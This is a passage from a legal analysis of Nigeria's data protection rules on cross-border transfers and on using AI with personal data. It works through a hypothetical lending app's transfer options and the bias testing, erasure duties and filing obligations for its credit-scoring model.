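An adequacy decision is the Commission's finding that a country protects data in ways "substantially similar" to the Act's. The Commission considers six criteria:

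- whether people have rights that they can enforce, and whether the rule of law holds;
- whether the Commission has an agreement with an authority there, for example on investigating breaches;
- how far public authorities can get at personal data;
- whether an effective data protection law exists;
- whether an independent regulator has adequate powers;
- the country's international commitments.

Schedule 5 makes some of these very demanding. People must face no "economic, social or political" barrier to enforcing their rights, so a country could fail because its lawyers are expensive. The Commission also refuses to count sub-national regulators as independent authorities, so California's privacy agency would not help the case for California or the United States. This fits awkwardly with section 42(4) of the Act, which lets the Commission approve a region within a country, although the Commission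 could still do so by relying on the national regulator.

A transfer instrument can be a code of conduct, a certification, binding corporate rules or standard contract clauses. Binding corporate rules govern transfers within a group of companies, while standard contract clauses bind a recipient outside the group. Oke (2026), in *Moving Personal Data Across Borders*, writes that an instrument counts only once the Commission has approved it. ALN's *What Constitutes Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Data* gives financial technology companies the same advice.

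The third route covers transfers the person has consented to after learning the risks, and transfers necessary for a contract with that person, a legal claim, an important public interest or someone's vital interests. It also covers transfers made solely for the person's benefit when it is impracticable to get their consent but they would likely give it. Schedule 5 limits this last ground to organisations known for charitable acts, a restriction that isn't in the Act.

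The Act may also allow a fourth option, in which the lender assesses a foreign law against the six criteria itself. Section 41 doesn't expressly require the Commission to have found that law adequate first, and it makes the organisation record the adequacy of the protection. Mondaq's *Cross Border Data Transfers* lists adequate protection by the recipient separately from an adequacy decision. Under section 42(6), though, the lender can't treat the Commission's silence as proof of adequacy.

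The Commission would probably object if a company relied only on its own assessment to send personal data abroad. In its annual report, the Commission describes controllers as "oblivious of their obligations in seeking the approval of the Commission" before transfers. But the Act contains no general duty to seek approval, and consent or a legal claim is enough for a transfer without it.

### Does every transfer need consent?

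Article 18(1)(e) requires consent before data goes to a country for which the Commission has made no adequacy decision. Taken literally, this would make the other two routes mostly useless. A company with approved contract clauses would still need every customer's consent, and a lender suing a borrower who had moved abroad would need the borrower's consent to send the file to a foreign lawyer.

This can't be right, because section 43 joins its grounds with "or", and Schedule 5 and the audit form both list consent as one option among several. Always asking for consent would not reconcile the two texts, since section 43 allows a transfer to protect the vital interests of someone who can't consent. If an unconscious patient's records had to go to a hospital in Ghana, the two rules would conflict, and in a conflict the Act prevails.

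Organisations can safely treat consent to a transfer as optional if they have another valid ground, but they should record that ground. The directive itself supports this reading, because Article 18 applies "without prejudice" to the Act and Article 45 makes Part VIII of the Act, which contains sections 41 to 43, the "overarching" rule on transfers.

### No approved countries, and an old list

The Commission appears to have published neither adequacy decisions nor standard clauses. Oke wrote in January 2026 that adequacy decisions were still to come. In ThisDay's *The Emerging $1 Trillion Economy Bottleneck* (30 November 2026), Olusegun Hamed Olugbile, who works in data protection compliance, urged the Commission to publish a register of decisions and approved instruments and to consider standard clauses.

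Adeola Oyinlade & Co's *Cross Border Data Transfers Under Nigeria's NDPA* says companies most commonly use standard clauses to send personal data abroad. It is unclear which clauses these could be, unless companies are submitting their own for approval.

The old list of more than 40 countries almost certainly no longer has legal effect. Oke says so, and Mondaq's *Nigeria's Data Protection Landscape* reports that the directive replaced both the 2019 Regulation and the Implementation Framework, which contained the list. There is only a weak argument that the Act's transitional rule preserves the list. Article 3(3) names only the Regulation, but the Framework existed to carry out the Regulation, and Article 45(2) now requires the Commission to evaluate countries under Schedule 5. The clause protecting past actions may cover transfers made before 20 March 2025, but it doesn't cover the new borrowers'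 data that the lending app sends abroad every day.

In May 2026 the Commission signed agreements with the Moroccan and Gambian regulators that include mutual legal assistance, according to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *A United Digital Front* (2026). These agreements help with one of the six criteria but aren't adequacy decisions. The Commission may also rely on another country's adequacy decision if that country weighed similar factors. ThisDay reports that the European Commission and Kenya's regulator finished negotiating mutual adequacy in November, so Kenya could become an easy candidate once the EU formally adopts its decision.

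### Choosing a route for the lending app

Suppose the lender's servers are in Ireland. The contract ground doesn't cover the transfer, because a loan doesn't make Irish hosting necessary when a data centre in Lagos could host the data. Schedule 5 also says that profit and business development are not compelling legal rights. The ground for legal claims covers the file of a borrower the lender is suing, but not the whole database.

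The lender could rely on borrowers' consent to send their data abroad, but borrowers can withdraw it at any time, and under Article 17 refusing consent must not harm their interests. The lender would therefore need storage in Nigeria for everyone who refused, and might as well keep all the data there.

The lender's best option is to ask the Commission to approve the clauses in its contract with the host. It should support its application with its latest compliance audit and evidence of the host's security standards, both of which the Commission may consider. Schedule 5 sets no deadline for an answer. Until the Commission approves the clauses, the cautious choice is to store new borrowers' data in Nigeria. If the lender can't do that, it should obtain properly informed consent and keep its own written assessment of Irish law as a second defence. The lender must file an impact assessment whichever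 ground it uses.

Some data may have to stay in Nigeria anyway. Oke notes that Bank Verification Number data, which identifies bank customers, can't leave without the central bank's express approval. ThisDay reports that from 1 January 2027, a central bank circular will also require payment transaction data generated in Nigeria to be stored and managed there. The circular's scope is unclear, so the lender should ask whether it covers repayment records. More rules may follow. *NDPC drafts new privacy rules for financial, telecom, hospitality sectors* (Nnamani, 2026) reported in June that the Commission had drafted a privacy framework for the financial industry.

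### Enforcement so far

The Commission's annual report records 146 investigations in 2025, down from 213 in 2024. It lists unauthorised transfers and unauthorised access among the main concerns but doesn't give the number of investigations that involved either.

The two big penalties involving transfers came before the directive took effect. The Commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice N766,242,500 for violations that included unlawful transfers. Oke dates the fine to 2024, but it seems to have come in July 2025. The Commission also imposed a $32.8 million remedial fee on Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, for what Oke calls "similar infractions". That order appears to date from February 2025, a month before the Commission issued the directive.

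Meta and the Commission then reached a settlement, which a court approved in 2025. allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026) describes a two-year programme that Meta agreed to support, covering training, public awareness and research, including research on cross-border transfers. The account mentions no payment and no new conditions on how Meta transfers data or reports breaches, so it gives other companies little guidance on either duty. The settlement leaves the Commission free to act against Meta again.

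Nigeria's consumer watchdog separately fined Meta $220 million. Meta lost its first appeal and was negotiating a settlement in September 2026, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

The Commission opened one investigation under the directive in August 2026, a forensic probe of the University of Lagos, Lotus Bank and a company called Hackerbella (Idowu, 2026, *NDPC begins forensic probe of UNILAG, Lotus Bank, Hackerbella*). The allegation is unlawful use of students' data, not late breach notices or unapproved transfers.

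After a leak, the lending app could owe more in compensation to borrowers than in penalties to the Commission. Prompt reporting can reduce the penalty, because the Commission must consider cooperation and efforts to limit the damage. But section 51 of the Act also lets people sue for harm from a violation. If a court awarded each of the 60,000 borrowers N1,000, the lender would owe N60 million, compared with a maximum penalty of N40 million.

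## What must be done before using AI on personal data

Article 43 of the directive applies to organisations that use, or plan to use, "emerging technologies" to process personal data, such as artificial intelligence, blockchain and the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and send data). An organisation must write down the system's limits, assess whom the system could harm, test it, fix or abandon it, and keep monitoring it after release. There is no size threshold, so a clinic with two doctors must meet these requirements if it uses AI to read patients' scans.

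### Which systems count

The directive doesn't define emerging technologies beyond those examples. Mondaq's *Use of Emerging Technologies in Data Processing* includes tools that make decisions "with little human involvement", such as fraud detection. Under that reading, even a scorecard with fixed points for salary and past repayments might count. The lending app's model learns from 60,000 borrowers' records, so it counts under any reading. Stren & Blan Partners' *Beyond Future AI Laws* likewise says that credit-scoring algorithms in general may already be subject to binding duties, whether or not Nigeria passes an AI law.

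The lender also uses AI on personal data if an employee pastes a borrower's complaint into a chatbot to draft a reply. It would need to cover such tools in its assessment or forbid staff to use them this way.

The directive does not cover AI models that use no personal data, such as one that forecasts rainfall from weather station readings or one that uses only truly anonymous records. It can cover some deepfakes but not others. allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026) describes scammers who put fabricated audio over a genuine video of the influencer Martins Vincent Otse to promote a fake way of earning money. They used his face and voice, which are personal data. A video of an invented doctor selling a fake cure could do as much damage without using anyone's personal data, and the victims would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud.

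### Setting the model's limits

The organisation starts by documenting "technical and organisational parameters", which are the rules it will build into the system. Article 43(2) lists six matters to take into account. The lender's document might include these rules:

| Matter | Rule for the scoring model |
|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions | Any applicant can choose a decision by a loan officer, who has the power to overrule the model |
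| Erasure | The lender leaves a deleted borrower out of the next quarterly retraining |
| Sensitive data | The model never receives face scans or information about health or religion |
| Children and vulnerable people | The app rejects applicants under 18 and offers help by phone to those who struggle with the form |
| Transfers abroad | Training takes place in Nigeria until the lender has a valid basis for using its foreign servers |
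| Privacy by design and by default | The app doesn't collect contact lists, and the model uses only 12 months of bank statements |

A lender that buys its model from another company still needs these rules. It is accountable for the firms it engages, so its contract with the seller should give it enough access to test the model.

### Consent to an automated decision

Section 37 of the Act gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a written law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person consents. The company must also have safeguards that let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

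Article 18(1)(f) of the directive mentions only consent. *GAID 2025 Unpacked (Series II)* (Jikenghan, 2025) uses the label "mandatory consents", which fits the wording of Article 18 better than the wording of the Act. The contract exception should still apply, for the same reason that consent isn't the only ground for sending data abroad.

The lender would still be unwise to rely on that exception. It would have to show that it can't make a loan without a fully automated decision, when loan officers could assess applicants themselves. Being cheaper and faster doesn't make automation necessary. Under Article 17(5), the Commission also applies strict scrutiny to most processing that doesn't rely on consent.

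If the lending app relies on consent, refusing must not harm the applicant's interests, so the app has to offer a human decision on similar terms and within a reasonable time. If applicants who choose a loan officer wait three weeks while everyone else gets an answer in two minutes, few of them have a real choice, and those who need money that night for a hospital bill have even less of one.

The lender also has to explain what people are agreeing to. Under the ethical standard in Article 42(2), it should disclose that it uses algorithms for profiling, what the risks are and how it reduces them.

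Neither the Act nor the directive specifies how much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated. Having an employee click "confirm" on 400 refusals a day probably isn't enough. A sensible test is whether the reviewer has the information, time and authority to reach a different decision, and sometimes reaches one.

### Testing for disparate outcomes

The lender must carry out an impact assessment that covers disparate outcomes and the vulnerability factors in Schedule 6. These factors include poor education, lack of access to online security support, financial difficulty and the others in the general template. The schedule calls them "indexes" but gives no scale for measuring them. The lender must consider them before and during processing.

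Next, the lender considers whether it can anonymise data when it collects it. It can't do this for a live application, since it has to know whom to pay. It could make its training records safer by removing names and phone numbers, but they would still be personal data, because a year of bank transactions may identify someone.

The lender must also consider testing the model in a low-risk environment. The general assessment template marks sandboxes, or controlled test environments, as "optional", but Article 43(5) turns the "suitability" of a safeguard into an obligation to take reasonable measures, and Article 43(4) requires repeated testing until the outcomes are satisfactory. The lender probably has to test the model but can choose how. Article 42(5) also mentions simulations, particularly where harm is likely.

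Suppose the lender runs its model on 10,000 recent applications, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from women. The model approves 3,600 of the men (60%) and 1,680 of the women (42%). The difference alone doesn't show that the model is unfair, because the women might have been less able to repay. Past records can't settle the question either, because nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

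To find out, the lender offers very small loans, without late fees, to 200 men and 200 women whom the model rejected. The model is meant to reject people with less than a 70% chance of repaying. Of the 200 women, 160 repay, compared with 120 of the men, so the model is underestimating how likely many of the women are to repay. The engineers find that it counts irregular bank deposits against applicants, including market traders who deposit cash when business is good. More of the women than the men are traders, so the engineers replace this measure with average monthly income and repeat both tests.

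| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, original model | 60% | 42% |
| Rejected applicants who repaid a trial loan, original model | 60% | 80% |
| Approval rate, revised model | 59% | 54% |
| Rejected applicants who repaid a trial loan, revised model | 60% | 62% |

The gap in approvals has shrunk from 18 percentage points to 5, and rejected men and women now repay at nearly the same rate. The lender could reasonably argue that most of the remaining gap reflects applicants' finances, though the trial is too small to prove it.

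Article 41(5) also prohibits discrimination based on ethnicity and religion, which is harder to test for than gender discrimination. The lender would generally need to know applicants' ethnicity and religion, which are sensitive data under the Act, and Article 18 lets it process them only with consent. The directive doesn't address this problem. The lender's best option is probably to ask a sample of volunteers for this information and keep their answers out of the live model.

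Under Article 21(2), if no contract is made, the company must destroy the applicant's data within six months, unless it has a justifiable reason to archive the data for a future legal claim. The lender therefore has to test its refusals soon after making them. It can keep anonymous totals, such as those in the table, indefinitely.

### How much disparity is too much?

The directive sets no numerical limit. Under the four-fifths rule, long used in American employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's approval rate was 70% of the men's in the first test and 92% in the second, so the revised model would pass. The directive doesn't oblige the Commission to accept that rule, and passing it wouldn't show that the model was right about any individual.

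The definitions of a disparate outcome don't help much. Article 42(5) treats an outcome as disparate if it is "adversely different from the original expectation of the processing". Read alone, this would not cover a lender that expected from the start to reject more women than men. Article 52 defines a disparate outcome far more broadly, as "an adverse effect of carrying out an appropriate task", with no mention of groups. It adds that the task "becomes inappropriate and unlawful if it could result in a disparate outcome".

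Any credit model could wrongly reject somebody, as could any human loan officer, so a literal reading of Article 52 would make all lending decisions based on personal data unlawful. Article 41(8) similarly prohibits any processing that "may result in harm", and the Commission could cite both provisions to support a very strict approach.

The literal reading is hard to reconcile with Article 43. The Commission would have no reason to make organisations look for disparate outcomes, address them and retest if the possibility of one already made the task illegal. Article 42(5) also says only that a disparate outcome "may" lead to liability, and only after an investigation. The more sensible interpretation is that a system is unlawful if it causes a serious adverse effect that the organisation can't justify or hasn't taken reasonable steps to fix. The lender should keep records of every test,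 including the first one with its poor results, because they are its best evidence that it took reasonable steps.

Section 37 of the Act deals with decisions made by automated systems, and section 24 requires fair processing, which Schedule 1 of the directive interprets as processing "free from prejudice and exploitation". Some commentators still doubt that data protection law covers this kind of harm. Godwin Agaba Ochube, in an opinion piece, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), goes too far in arguing that the Act "governs what happens to data, not what complex AI systems do with it", and that profiling and automated bias largely fall outside its enforcement scope. The argument is stronger as a complaint about enforcement in practice, because the rules are vague and no penalty for a biased algorithm seems to have been imposed under them.

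### Borrowing a standard from elsewhere

Under Article 35, an organisation that needs a specific directive from the Commission can ask it to approve an outside standard as a benchmark. Possible subjects include automated decision-making and the deployment of AI. A lender, for example, could propose a foreign financial regulator's method for testing credit models, which might supply the threshold that the GAID lacks.

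Its application would have to identify the author and jurisdiction of the standard, describe three use cases, and state any disadvantages as well as benefits. The Commission "may" approve it within 30 days if it is consistent with the Act. Article 35 doesn't specify what happens if the Commission doesn't respond, so the lender shouldn't treat silence as approval. An approved benchmark wouldn't override a borrower's rights, but it would be much easier to defend than a threshold the lender invented.

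Anigbogu describes the directive as a "compliance blueprint" at a time of disruptive technologies. That is a fair description of the steps it sets out for AI, but engineers would still have to find most of the measurements elsewhere.

### When to stop

If repeated changes don't produce satisfactory outcomes, Article 43(4) allows the organisation to "wholly discard" the system because of an "unmitigable risk to privacy". That wording fits the lender's problem poorly, because a model can discriminate against women even if every record stays secret.

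Article 44(3) requires organisations to avoid or stop using any AI system that is "impossible to operate" without violating international human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights. The provision refers to the United Nations resolution on artificial intelligence, which isn't binding in itself, but the directive uses the mandatory word "shall". It is hard to show that a system is impossible to operate lawfully, since someone can usually imagine a lawful way to run it. The "undue risks" condition is likely to matter more, although the directive doesn't explain which risks are undue.

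The revised scoring model would probably pass an audit, but a feature that guessed applicants' ethnicity from their surnames and raised their interest rates on that basis would not. The lender should remove any such feature without waiting for an audit.

If the model passes, the lender must monitor it wherever it is used. The lender could check approval rates every month, review complaints, and repeat its tests each time it retrains the model. It should also decide in advance what would make it suspend the model, such as the women's approval rate falling below 85% of the men's, a limit the lender would choose itself. Setting this limit is easier before the lender has a financial reason to ignore it.

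### Erasing someone from a trained model

Under Article 38, people can have their data erased in several circumstances, for example if the company relies on their consent and they withdraw it. Erasing data is harder with a trained model than with a database, because thousands of records together shaped the model's numerical settings, and deleting one borrower's record afterwards doesn't change those settings.

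The simplest remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data. The lender already retrains every three months, so this costs it little. For a company that trained a large language model on billions of documents, retraining for each request would be prohibitively expensive. Engineers have developed quicker ways to make models "unlearn" data, but it is hard to prove that none of the data's influence remains.

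Personal data on a blockchain is hard to delete. Each block contains a code calculated from the previous block, so changing an old record breaks the links after it, and many computers may hold copies. If the lender recorded loans on a blockchain, it should store only a random token there and keep the borrower's details in an ordinary database. It could then delete the details, leaving a token that can no longer be traced to anyone.

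Article 43(2) mentions tokens and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as possible ways to address the problem of erasing personal data from AI systems. Under Article 43(5), the word "possibility" implies a duty to take reasonable measures, so an organisation needs a good reason to put real personal data into a system if it can't later remove that data. The directive leaves open whether a model still contains someone's personal data after the organisation has deleted the original record. If it does, a lender that retrains its model every quarter may have to retrain it immediately after deleting a record.

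### What to file, and when

Article 43 requires an organisation to file its parameters and its impact assessment in its annual audit return. The general rule in Article 28 also requires it to submit the assessment before processing starts. If the lender launches a new model in April 2027, the Commission should have the assessment by then but might not see the parameters until March 2028.

The audit form in Schedule 2 has no section on AI. The lender states its lawful basis for profiling, whether it deployed new technology in the past year, and whether it considered the Act when designing and testing that technology, but has nowhere to describe parameters or report approval rates. This omission looks like a drafting oversight rather than an exemption. The form already treats a privacy checklist for staff as an annex, so the lender should attach its parameters the same way. If the online portal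 doesn't accept them, the lender should send them to the Commission separately and keep proof.

The gap is larger for organisations in the lowest registration class, which file no audit return. Suppose a start-up uses AI to screen job applications from 800 people. It must still set parameters, test its system and submit an impact assessment, because scoring people requires one. But it has no return to attach the parameters to, so the Commission may see them only if it asks. The same is true of organisations too small to register. A start-up could close most of the gap by including the parameters in its assessment.

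### Proposals for new rules

In June 2026 the Commission announced that it would seek to amend the Act to address AI. Ojuokaiye (2026), in *NDPC Eyes Data Law Amendment To Address AI, Privacy Concerns*, reported that Olatunji, the Commission's head, wanted the law to mention AI, robotics and big data specifically. Olatunji also warned against leaving everything to AI. The law firm OAL responded that the rules "are about to get significantly stricter", which seems premature. Naming AI in the Act would change little for the lender, since the directive already names it. A statutory test for unfair outcomes, or a definition of a solely automated decision, would matter much more.

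Olatunji spoke about AI again in October, saying that the Commission intended to regulate it and that companies must handle training data lawfully. EconoTimes noted that he gave no date and identified no draft rule. The Commission might not have to wait for the legislature, because Article 50 lets it supplement the directive at any time. The financial-sector privacy framework that Nnamani reported in June would be an obvious place for a standard on credit scoring, but it is unclear whether the draft contains one.

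The broader proposal is the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which mainly covers electronic transactions and government services but also includes rules for AI. In July 2026 Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, said the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It appears not to have become law by 30 October, when the analysis that allAfrica carried still described a "regulatory void".

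Salisu said the bill divides AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements. A version from Nigeria's National Assembly includes enforcement orders and annual impact assessment reports on AI systems. It also provides for official sandboxes. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* explains that companies could use these to test products under regulators' supervision. The directive has no equivalent, so a company has to arrange its own tests and judge the results.

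The bill would also require "AI agents" to cooperate with both the Commission and the National Information Technology Development Agency. IAPP's account suggests the term means those who control AI systems, not autonomous software. If the bill passes in this form, the lending app's operator could have to answer to two regulators for the same scoring model and file an annual AI report on top of its existing paperwork.
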